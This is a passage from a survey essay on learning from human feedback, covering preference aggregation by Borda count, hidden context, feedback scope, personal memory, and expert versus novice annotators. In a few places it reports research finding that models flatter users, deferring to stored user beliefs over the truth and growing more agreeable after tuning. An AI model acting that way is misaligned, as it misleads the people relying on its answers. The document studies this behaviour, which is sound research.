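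*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver and worse for one that sometimes drifts. A judge who overestimates how well the car drives will prefer the cliff road, and training on that preference may send the car over the edge.

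To test whether beliefs matter in practice, the researchers showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well and another group a video of it drifting and crashing. A third group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster and a more cautious drive, all legal. People who had seen the crash chose caution more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis covered 46 people per group and included only answers they gave with extreme confidence.

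According to the theory, if a judge misestimates the value of one action by δ, the trained agent's expected total reward falls by at most δ/(1−γ), where γ is a number below 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.9, an error of 1 can lower that reward by up to 10. The proof assumes noiseless preferences and a problem small enough that every situation can be listed.

In a simulated grid with cliffs, feedback usually gave the best result when judges had correct beliefs about how often the agent acted at random. When the agent never did, judges who knew this produced an average reward of 7.92, against 3.47 for judges who thought it acted at random half the time. But when the agent acted at random 10% of the time, judges who thought it never did produced a higher reward than judges who knew the true rate (3.11 against 1.47). So accurate beliefs seem worth having, but they don't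 guarantee a better result. Dandekar and colleagues advise showing judges typical behaviour from the current model before they start, and warn that hand-picking the examples would be manipulation.

### Feedback that users give without being asked

Users often comment on a reply without being asked. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, took 300 conversations from LMSYS and removed those that were offensive or not in English. Of the 223 that remained, 77 contained feedback, 101 pieces in all. Users rephrased their request 37 times, asked for clarification 24 times, corrected the model 18 times, said it was wrong without explaining 13 times and praised it 9 times.

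The team then gave a language model descriptions of these five categories and had it find the feedback. In the 300 test conversations, it marked 134 passages, of which 58 were right (43% precision), and it found 58% of all the feedback (recall). The method extracted about 174,000 examples from a million conversations. A large share of these may not be feedback as a careful reader would define it, though the researchers consider many of the errors debatable.

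Most of the gain from training on about 8,000 praised replies probably came from training on chats of any kind. A human judge preferred the trained models to the originals in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. But when the team trained the largest model on randomly chosen chats instead, GPT-4 as judge preferred it to the original 75% of the time, compared with 78% for the model trained on praised replies. Two other automatic judges put the difference at 4 and 6 points.

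Later results are mixed. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite replies that users had complained about, taking the complaint into account, and trained smaller models on the rewrites. With WildChat data, one smaller model, Vicuna, rose from 6.09 to 6.86 on a test of short questions but fell from 26.0 to 23.4 on a test of longer, harder ones. Training it on the stronger model's fresh answers to random prompts raised its score on the harder test to 28.7. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess unspoken wishes may make a model follow clear instructions less closely. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), by contrast, describes training a model toward the reply it would have given if it had already seen the user's next message. With WildChat conversations, this improved results on standard benchmarks without harming other abilities.

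Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure success. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, deliberately damaged good answers and asked models to repair them. A large model repaired 95.6% with feedback and 86.3% without it, while a small model repaired 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without it. When the large model succeeded only with feedback, an AI judge preferred the successful repair to the failed one just 54.6% of the time. Evaluations that rely on AI judges can therefore miss a real benefit of feedback.

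The same study roughly measures how much of this feedback is local. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, that correction may not suit the next person who asks. An AI model judged that only 47.9% of the complaints and corrections in real chats should apply to everyone who asks the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of these judgments.

### Estimating how carefully users answer

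Some chatbots occasionally show users two replies and ask which is better. These users know what they wanted, but may click at random, and the company can't easily slip in test questions or ask them twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two replies from models of unequal strength. A careful user should pick the stronger model's reply more often, while a careless one will pick each about half the time. If μ is the probability that a fully attentive user prefers the stronger model, and η is a user's attentiveness from 0 to 1, then

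$$P(\text{user picks the stronger model}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Suppose μ is 0.9 and a user picks the stronger model in 35 of 50 comparisons, or 70%. Then 0.2 = η × 0.4, so η is 0.5. This calculation doesn't require knowing which reply was better in any single comparison. With only 50 choices the estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 0.16, so the method also estimates how attentiveness varies across all users and combines this with each user's record.

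The choices alone can't separate attentiveness from the gap between the models. A fully attentive user would pick the stronger model 60% of the time if μ were 0.6, but so would a mostly careless user if μ were 1. Cai and Li therefore suggest that staff or language experts first label a few dozen examples to estimate μ.

They tested the idea on 400 simulated users, using a reward model in place of a careful person. Training only on feedback from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised the trained model's win rate over its starting version by 1 to 6 percentage points. Filtering brought no gain when the two replies came from the same model.

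The main weakness is the assumption that μ is the same for everyone. Suppose ward nurses prefer the weaker model's replies because they leave out the "ask your doctor" warning. The nurses would look careless, and the filter would delete some of the most informed judgments in the data. Cai and Li propose grouping users or taking their prompts into account when preferences differ, which again requires a record of who was asking and why.

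### A record to keep with each label

In *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues define a situation as the user, the AI and their context at one point in time. They argue for "situated annotation", which records each judgment in relation to its situation. The table uses invented details to show what that could mean for the nurse's thumbs-down.

| Field | Entry for the nurse |
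|---|---|
| Purpose of collecting it | Evidence about what hospital staff need |
| Setting | Ordinary work on a ward, using the staff assistant |
| Judge | A nurse, competent to carry out dosing orders, untested on what patients at home need to read |
| Author of the prompt | The nurse |
| Instructions to the judge | None |
| Interface | Thumbs up or down on one reply, no alternative on screen |
| Known to the judge, missing from the prompt | The doctor's order lets nurses halve the tablet |
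| Reason | The warning repeats a step the doctor has already taken |
| Model | Version number and the hospital's instructions to it |
| Earlier exposure | Third reply that shift with the same warning |
| Time before clicking | Four seconds |

Software can fill in most of these fields. Only the reason and the missing fact require asking the nurse, who may be too busy to answer. The hospital could instead supply the missing fact by including its standing orders in the assistant's instructions, which would also give the model that fact.

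Keeping the record reduces privacy. Liu and colleagues list leaks of private information among the risks of training on people's conversations, and this table adds details that could identify the speaker. If a dozen nurses work on the ward, the job title and the exact time may identify one of them. The hospital could also match the time to a patient's chart. A nurse who suspects that managers can read complaints about the hospital's software may stop making them.

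The maker can reduce the risk by storing "hospital ward" instead of the ward's name, the month instead of the time, and a random code instead of the nurse's name. Removing the code would be safer, but then the maker couldn't estimate how carefully the nurse answers or tell whether ten complaints came from ten nurses or one. If the maker can keep only two fields, the job and the doctor's order are the ones to keep, because they explain most of the thumbs-down and identify almost nobody.

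## Deciding how far a piece of feedback should apply

A record of where a judgment came from helps only if the developer uses it. Developers who pool all the judgments ignore that record, which does little harm when the people who made the comparisons agree, or disagree only through carelessness. When they disagree for reasons the data doesn't include, the trained model's preferences may match neither the majority's nor the average person's.

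### What one score does with a divided audience

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when hidden context affects the comparisons, a reward model learns to rank answers by Borda count. This voting rule gives each option a point for every rival ranked below it on each ballot.

Suppose the ward assistant has three possible answers to a question about halving a tablet. Answer A has no warning, B ends with one line about asking a doctor, and C adds several paragraphs of warnings. Hospital staff make up 60% of the judges and rank A over B over C. The other 40% are people at home, who rank B over C over A. An answer's Borda score is the share of judges who prefer it to one of the other two answers, plus the share who prefer it to the other.

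| Answer | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (no warning) | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B (one line) | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C (several paragraphs) | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

B wins, although most judges ranked A first. Without C, A would win by 0.6 to 0.4. So whether the warning is kept depends on whether the data include C, a long-winded answer that no judge ranked first.

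This happens because, when every pair appears equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores make each answer's predicted share of wins equal its actual share. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the answer with the most wins must get the highest score. In this example, B's fitted score is about 0.31 above A's, and A's is about 1.24 above C's. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of people would choose B over A, when only 40% would. Collecting more comparisons from the same people would not correct this, because no three scores can reproduce all three splits.

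B is arguably a decent compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But Borda count is easy to manipulate. If the staff falsely reported that they preferred C to B, B's score would fall to 0.8 and A would win.

It also ignores how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention it less to everyone. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain 20 points. Users gain 3.2 points on average, yet 80% of the comparisons go against mentioning it. If the poorer students gained only 2 points, users would lose 0.4 points on average, but the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm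 can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons. They add that giving more weight to strong preferences is also risky, since the people with the most extreme preferences may want something harmful.

A theorem also shows that if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit. Pooling feedback should therefore still work when judges are merely distracted. Problems arise when differences in context favour particular answers, as the difference between the ward and the home does.

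Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that direct preference optimization also ranks by Borda count. In one of their examples, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Medium wins under Borda count, although it has the lowest average benefit. They also estimated preferences from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. For 306 of these, the Borda ranking depended on how often each option appeared in the comparisons, and for 136 of those the top option could change.

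To do better, a developer needs to know something about who made each judgment. Shirali and colleagues found that it helps just to know which pairs of comparisons came from the same person, because the developer can then estimate how much preferences vary between people and partly correct for it. The data can identify each nurse by a random code instead of a name.

If every type of user judges every pair, the developer can in theory recover the best single policy. But the method discards every pair on which the types disagree, and Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any direct method of this kind must do so. In an experiment with simulated users who wanted long, short or medium text, training on pairs where all three types agreed took a lot of extra labelling and raised agreement with the true average preference modestly, from 67.4% to 71.7%. Shirali and colleagues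 suggest that training a reward model for each type and averaging the scores may be more practical.

### Detecting hidden context

A developer who doesn't know what is missing can still look for signs that something is. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number. In the simpler version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is

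$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. Suppose the means differ by 1. If both spreads are 0.5, the model expects 92% of judges to pick A. If both spreads are 2, it expects 64%. A large spread means that the answer's value depends on something the model can't see.

The summary measure is r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from visible differences between answers:

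$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the means}}{\text{variance of the means} + \text{average of the squared spreads}}$$

The team tested this on Bai and colleagues' data, in which some workers had picked the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. The r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons and 0.53 for the two combined without labels. The drop shows that the combined data mix two standards. But a low r² doesn't identify which fact is missing, and there is no obvious cutoff for "low", since a second version of the method gave only 0.63 and 0.53 on the separate sets. A developer would have to compare values, for example by checking whether r² rises once the reward model can see the judge's setting.

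The spread of possible scores can also be used to make a model safer. The team collected pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, and counted how often a reward model scored the harmful response higher. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data did so 25.1% of the time. Scoring each response by the 1st percentile of its possible scores cut this to 13.4% with the second version of the method, though accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model. This rule gives a low score to any answer that does badly under some hidden standard, which suits safety but would favour the blandest answers on matters of taste.

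### How a comment about one situation spreads

Written comments look easier to keep local, because people can state the limits. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, tested how well language models respect limits in comments like "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." They wrote 50 comments, had GPT-4 write 50 more, and sorted prompts into three groups for each comment. One comment asks that answers to Python coding questions contain only code. For this comment, a request to write a queue in Python is in scope. A question about whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing is near scope, because it resembles the target but needs an ordinary answer. A question about the Haitian revolution is out of scope.

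Their method, C3PO, builds its own training data. GPT-4 lists categories of prompts to which the comment could apply and writes in-scope and near-scope prompts for them, while the out-of-scope prompts come from an existing collection. The model answers every prompt as it normally would, then revises its in-scope answers to follow the comment. Training minimises a combined loss:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}}(\text{in scope}) + \lambda_1 L_{\text{SFT}}(\text{out of scope}) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{SFT}}(\text{near scope})$$

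The direct preference optimization (DPO) term pushes the model toward its revised answers and away from the originals. The other two terms use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the model to reproduce its own earlier answers wherever the comment doesn't apply. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly training preserves the old behaviour.

The table gives average results over the 100 comments for a small open model, Mistral 7B. The in-scope score runs from −1 to 1, with higher scores for following the comment better than the original model did. The other column measures how much behaviour changed on near-scope and out-of-scope prompts, and its ideal value is zero.

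| Method | Follows the comment in scope | Changes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Comment in the prompt, with an instruction to apply it only where relevant | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| The same, with reasoning about relevance first | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| DPO term alone | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| Imitating revised answers, with the old behaviour protected | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

C3PO cut unwanted change by about 70% compared with putting the comment in the prompt, but its in-scope score was about a sixth lower. That seems a good trade for most uses. A version that protected the old behaviour too strictly, by making the model match its original word-by-word probabilities, followed the comments much less well.

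The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about scope. The test prompts came from the same categories as the training prompts, so the results don't show what happens in situations GPT-4 didn't generate. The method also needs written feedback. A nurse who writes "leave out the doctor line when a standing order covers the dose" tells the model a good deal about where the comment applies, but a thumbs-down on the same reply doesn't indicate where it applies. Even the written comment fails if the prompt doesn't show whether there is a standing order, because the same prompt would then be both in scope and near scope.

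Later work keeps more of the wording. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains a model directly on comments without first reducing them to a score, which should at least preserve any limits people state. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sorts such methods by when the comment takes effect. The same comment can redirect a single reply, persist as a note in the system's memory, or change the model's weights and so affect every later user. A developer can therefore limit how far feedback applies by choosing where to store it.

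| Way of limiting scope | Where the feedback sits | What the system must know to use it | What a new user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory or instructions | Text added to the user's prompt | Which notes matter for this question | The standard model |
| Reward model that reads the context | One shared scorer | The setting, described in words | A guess from similar settings |
| Group model | A scorer or model for each group | The user's group | The model of whichever group the system assigns |
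| Personal model | A short set of numbers for each user | The user's identity | A generic profile |
| Global model with a safety floor | One shared model, plus limits that local feedback can't override | Only what the limits mention | The same as everyone else |

### Notes about the user

Memory is the most local option and the easiest to undo, since deleting a note removes its effect, but it is hard to decide when a note is relevant. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to help them sleep, where the preference should be ignored. In their tests, people ignored irrelevant preferences 86% of the time, while four models did so between 6% and 38% of the time. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models do worse, but their results only partly support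 this. GPT-5 (12%) did worse than GPT-4.1 (28%) and DeepSeek-V3 (38%), but the smallest model scored lowest (6%).

The format of the notes makes some difference. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often notes from one part of a user's life affected answers about another. Sorting the notes under headings such as health and finance, and letting the sorting model add headings, reduced these leaks by an average of 8.8 percentage points across seven models. A stricter method, which showed the model only notes that closely resembled the question, cut leaks from 56.2% to 24.4% but raised failures to use a helpful note from 23.3% to 71.3%. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) also found models that could recall a user's preferences but didn't act on them, especially in questions about health and emotions.

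Users don't clearly prefer answers that draw on their notes, even when the notes are accurate. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared answers to their own past questions, one written with access to their personal notes and one without. They preferred the answer with notes 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9%, and called the rest about the same. When the researchers told the model to use personal details wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. Automatic judges chose the personalised answers much more often than the users did. A company that relies on such judges will probably overestimate the benefits of personalisation.

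The alternative is a reward model that reads the context and scores answers accordingly. Current reward models are not very good at this. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 of them on prompts that each made only one answer suitable, for instance by describing a particular scenario. The best model picked the right answer 49.27% of the time.

Giving one reward model several internal scorers may also help with conflicting labels. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated robots, using four scorers and a component that sets how much each one counts. This method had the best average result in each of three sets of tasks, though not on every task. But the component uses only the robot's movements as input, so it can't help when two groups judge the same movement differently.

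### Countries, groups and individuals

The best evidence is that preferences differ a great deal within countries as well as between them, so a model for each country would serve many of that country's citizens badly. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, showing each person 20 everyday prompts with four possible responses. The responses varied in whether they reflected religious and traditional values or secular ones, and in whether they favored individual autonomy or economic and physical security. In every country most people were near the middle, but a substantial share fell clearly into each combination of values.

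Country still matters for some questions. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), when annotators compared human-written morals for stories, they reliably favoured those from their own culture. But they preferred morals written by language models to human ones in every condition. People's abstract preferences can differ by culture even when most of them choose the more polished text.

Group models need many judges per group, and some projects have few. *CARE* (2025) relied on two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese native speakers for its main cultural judgments. A second set of nine annotators mostly agreed with them, which suggests the judgments are reliable for questions with a shared cultural answer but shows little about how much Japanese people differ from one another.

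Reward models also perform better for some cultures than for others. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) tested them on questions for ten cultures, and the top model's scores ranged from 67.6 for Arabic to 78.1 for German.

The choice of answers to compare can hide local preferences. In the five-country study, ordinary sampling from 21 models produced sets of four responses, and on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional response. People can't choose an answer they aren't shown, so training a separate model for religious users on such data would achieve little. Asking a single model to write four responses representing diverse values raised the figure to 60%. Collecting feedback for local use therefore starts with generating answers that the groups would disagree about.

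A developer can also model each person instead of grouping people. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of this so far in *PRISM-X*. They tuned a model in two ways on the PRISM data set, in which people from 75 countries had rated model answers. One version trained on everyone's judgments together. The other also learned a short set of numbers for each person, made by blending patterns shared by all users, and placed it in front of that person's prompts. Two years later, 530 of the original participants talked with both versions, as well as an untuned model and a model given only a written description of them, without knowing which was which.

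Participants preferred both tuned models to the other two, but the personal version was only marginally better than the pooled one. This would surprise anyone who expects local feedback to matter a great deal. The two-year gap may partly explain the small difference, since people's preferences could have changed. PRISM also gave each person few chances to show distinctive preferences, as participants averaged about 46 ratings each and the answers were under 50 words.

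Both kinds of tuning made the model wordier and more inclined to agree with users and act like a companion. People rewarded these qualities in short conversations, but Kirk and colleagues warn that the long-term effects may be harmful.

### The case for global treatment

Kirk and colleagues' result is a good argument for pooling, and there is a statistical reason to expect it. If 60% of a group prefers an answer, an estimate of that share has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points with 1,000 judgments and about 11 points with 20. A local estimate from 20 judgments may therefore be further from the group's real preference than the global average is.

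Preferences from one subject can also carry over surprisingly well to others. *WorldPM* (2025) trained reward models on votes from the mathematics board of StackExchange, a question-and-answer site. These models did about as well on general preference tests as models trained on votes from the whole site, presumably because mathematicians, like everyone else, prefer clear answers that address the question.

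The reply is that sparse data call for borrowing from the global average, which doesn't require adopting it completely. A standard approach combines the two:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{n \times \text{local} + k \times \text{global}}{n + k}$$

Here *n* is the number of local judgments and *k* is how many judgments the global figure should count for. Suppose 30% of people overall prefer the answer without a warning, *k* is 50, and 18 of 20 ward nurses (90%) prefer it. The estimate for the ward is (20 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.3) / 70, or about 47%. With 200 nurses' judgments at the same rate, it would be 78%. The ward gets its own behaviour only once there is enough evidence from its nurses. Kirk and colleagues' personal model does something similar by building each profile from patterns shared across users.

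Another argument for global treatment is fairness. People who ask the same question might reasonably expect the same answer, and Shirali and colleagues point out that weighting some users more than others needs strong justification. This argument is most persuasive for facts such as a drug's maximum dose, which shouldn't depend on the user's country or politics. It is less persuasive when the right answer depends on circumstances, because the nurse with a doctor's order and the person at home aren't really asking the same question.

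González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, offer a more philosophical argument for using diverse judges together. Like Coyne, they start from the idea that social position affects what people notice. Their example is female primatologists, who drew attention to the active role of female primates in social hierarchies. If each group trained only its own model, each might keep its blind spots. This argument supports recruiting diverse judges more strongly than it supports averaging their answers. In the tradition they cite, people correct one another's errors through discussion, but annotators normally don't see one another's reasons, and a Borda count doesn't collect reasons.

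Local feedback can also lead a model to tell each group what it likes to hear. Hannoon and colleagues found that a model with notes on a user's beliefs deferred to those beliefs over the truth in about 96% of test cases, and sorting the notes barely helped. The tests were designed to provoke this, so the rate in ordinary use is surely lower. But global training doesn't prevent flattery either. The pooled model in *PRISM-X* also became more agreeable, because most users prefer a model that agrees with them.

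The strongest reason to apply feedback globally is safety. If a group of users can train a model to help with something dangerous, people outside the group bear the consequences. Shirali and colleagues accept that one policy for everyone may be better when a widely shared notion of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences.

This doesn't require making everything global. A developer can fix a safety floor and let local feedback decide among the answers above it. If r_g is the reward model for group *g*, s is a safety score that is the same for everyone, and c is the minimum, the model should give

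$$\text{the answer } y \text{ with the highest } r_g(y), \text{ among those with } s(y) \ge c$$

Ward staff might rate a dangerous shortcut at 2.5, the answer with no warning at 2.0 and the one with a one-line warning at 1.5. If the shortcut falls below the floor, the ward gets the answer with no warning, however many nurses prefer the shortcut.

The floor can apply to everyone and still have different effects in different places. Requiring a warning in every dosing answer would bring back the sentence the nurse disliked. Requiring one unless the prompt contains a valid order would protect the person at home without adding the warning on the ward. The second rule is harder to enforce, since a user at home could pretend to have an order. A later section discusses who gets to write such rules and how much risk they should accept.

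### Testing scope by leaving out a whole setting

A developer can measure whether feedback from one setting predicts judgments in another. Developers usually train a reward model on most of the data and test it on the rest, which shows whether it learned the preferences of the settings it was trained on. To test whether those preferences hold elsewhere, the developer has to leave an entire setting out of training. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) describes a strict version, in which a developer trains a reward model on one area of preference and tests it on all the others, without using any examples from those areas at any stage of training or tuning.

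Many tests that sound similar are weaker. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trained reward models for particular countries on PRISM data and held out about 15% of the users in each country. That shows whether a model works for Chileans it wasn't trained on, but not whether judgments from Chile apply in Mexico. Kirk and colleagues came closer to the test a developer needs by including one topic, emotional wellbeing, that was missing from the training data. *PersRM-R1* (2025) reports that a personal reward model stayed accurate on genres of writing it hadn't seen, so learned preferences sometimes carry over.

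The developer should look at each setting separately, because an average can hide the settings where a model is least safe to use. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) describes a small model trained to read simulated users' reactions as approval or complaint, with a target of mistaking no more than 3% of complaints for approval. Kongsilp then retrained it nine times, each time leaving out one type of task and testing on that type. Four types met the target, the best at 0.5%, and three only just missed it, but the error rate was 6.9% for writing and 8.1% for booking and ordering.

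For the ward assistant, a developer could train one reward model on feedback from staff in wards, clinics and pharmacies, and another on feedback from people at home. Both would predict the choices of a separate group of people at home. Suppose the home-trained model gets 70% right overall and the staff-trained model gets 67.5%. With 400 test comparisons, each figure has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the gap looks like noise and the developer might decide to pool all the feedback.

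That would be a mistake if the errors were concentrated in one kind of comparison. Suppose 20 of the 400 comparisons depend on whether an answer includes a warning. The staff-trained model could match the home-trained one on the other 380 and get only 4 of these 20 right, which would produce the 67.5% above. A score of 20% where guessing gives 50% means the preference has reversed between the two settings. So the developer should identify in advance the comparisons where the settings are likely to differ and report the results on them separately.

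If the staff-trained model does as well as the home-trained one on those comparisons too, pooling is reasonable. If it does worse but still better than guessing, combining local and global estimates makes sense. If it does worse than guessing, the ward's feedback on warnings should apply only on the ward. The test needs some judgments from people at home, so a developer who has none should apply the feedback only on the ward until they collect some.

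## Choosing experts or novices to give the feedback

Once a developer knows where a judgment will apply, they still have to choose who makes it. Coyne advises putting questions of fact to experts, but experts are scarce and expensive, and a group of novices can sometimes do as well as one expert. Researchers can measure how often by having experts and novices judge the same items.

### How many novices match one expert

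Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to repeat five language tasks that experts had already done. In one task, ten workers rated each of 100 news headlines from 0 to 100 on six emotions. The researchers measured the correlation between a person's ratings and the experts' average, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. A single expert scored 0.58 against the other experts and a single worker scored 0.42. The average of four workers' ratings did as well as a single expert, though the number of workers needed varied a lot by emotion.

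| Emotion | One expert | One worker | Average of ten workers | Workers needed to match one expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 2 |
| Disgust | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Sadness | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 2 |
| Joy | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 7 |
| Surprise | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 9 |
| Fear | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | More than 10 |

Averaging removes the errors that workers make independently and keeps the ones they share. If *r* is one worker's correlation with the experts and ρ is the correlation between two workers, the average of *n* workers has a correlation of about

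$$r_n = r\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}}$$

For joy, *r* is 0.34 and a ρ of 0.21 fits the published results, so seven workers reach 0.60. Adding more workers can't raise that figure above r/√ρ, which is about 0.74 here. For fear, the same calculation suggests that about 15 workers would match one expert. A misconception that workers share lowers *r* and raises ρ, which lowers this limit.

The 7,000 headline ratings cost $2 in total. The workers also read 177 sentences containing the word "president" and chose which meaning applied. Their majority choice differed from the expert label only once, in a sentence about the president of Egypt that the expert had wrongly labeled "head of a company".

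Snow and colleagues chose tasks that they expected non-experts to find natural and learnable, with answers that were numbers or multiple choice. Their results are good evidence for using novices on such tasks, but they don't show that averaging the answers of ten people without medical training would give the right dose of a drug.

### Experts and crowdworkers judging the same chatbot answers

The closest equivalent for chatbots is MultiPref, a data set of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the experts as people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. That is a looser standard than tested competence on the question.

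MultiPref's creators assumed that people within each group would judge alike. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts judging a pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. To compare the groups fairly, Jha kept only the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The groups reached different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs (counting a tie as a verdict) and named opposite winners on 9.2%.

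The 9.2% is hard to interpret. Jha calls it a floor because the pairs on which each group agrees internally are probably easier. On the full data set, the figure ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how the analyst breaks ties within a group. On MT-Bench, another data set, the benchmark's creators and the experts they recruited picked opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable items. If two qualified groups disagree about that often, much of the gap between experts and crowdworkers may be ordinary disagreement rather than an effect of expertise. Neither data set has an independent answer key to show who was right.

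The six models ranked in the same order whether experts or novices gave the feedback, because the differences between the groups went in both directions and cancelled out. Jha estimates that with ten models, switching groups would change the order 86% of the time. A reward model learns from individual comparisons, so Jha expects the choice of group to matter more when training one, but didn't test this.

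*HelpSteer3-Preference* required annotators to have a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for the 13 languages besides English. A reward model trained on only the 4,918 science comparisons scored 78.4% on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, while one trained on 18,638 general comparisons, nearly four times as many, scored 77.1%. But the two sets cover different topics, and specialists and general annotators didn't rate the same items, so the result can't isolate the effect of expertise.

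The code results went the other way. A reward model trained only on the engineers' comparisons got 54.8% on the coding questions of JudgeBench, another test, while the one trained on general comparisons got 59.5%. The team attributes this to JudgeBench rewarding only correct code, while the engineers had instructions to consider comments and coding style as well. Expert feedback can therefore be poor training data when the experts judge by different criteria from those the model is tested on.

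### Medicine and law

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated the same chatbot answers to patient-style questions. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. Laypeople put more trust in the Gemini answers that physicians rated as more accurate. These patterns are only suggestive, because the groups were small, the laypeople were about 25 years old on average, and most of the physicians were still in specialist training. They fit the explanation that physicians and patients notice different things about the same answer.

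Comparisons between doctors and chatbots have mixed results. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review, reports that in many studies evaluators found the model's answers more complete or helpful, and patients often liked the extra detail. Physicians did as well or better on some specialised questions. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, physicians outperformed ChatGPT at advising on drug treatment. But the evaluators, who had three different levels of experience, recognised the chatbot's replies at least 98.6% of the time, so their opinions about chatbots could have influenced the ratings. The chatbot's replies were also longer, with a median of 186 words against the physicians' 77.

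In a legal-advice task in *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), the human expert scored below every AI model. Evaluators praised GPT-4's answer as well structured and empathetic, and 18 of them thought a human had written it, compared with 16 for the expert's answer. But a client could value structure and empathy in an answer that gets the law wrong, so this result supports using models to write clear advice more strongly than it supports trusting them to get the law right.

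### Writing, where the two groups want different things

Fiction has no errors as clear-cut as a wrong drug dose. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 writers from leading creative writing programmes and several AI models write excerpts of up to 450 words, each imitating one of 50 acclaimed authors. The same writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work.

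The table shows the results for writing quality. An odds ratio above 1 means that readers favoured the AI text. Kappa measures how much people agree beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| AI text | Trained writers: odds ratio | Trained writers: kappa | General readers: odds ratio | General readers: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models given instructions and examples | 0.13 | 0.41 | 1.82 | 0.08 |
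| Model further trained on the author's complete works | 1.87 | 0.67 | 5.42 | 0.12 |

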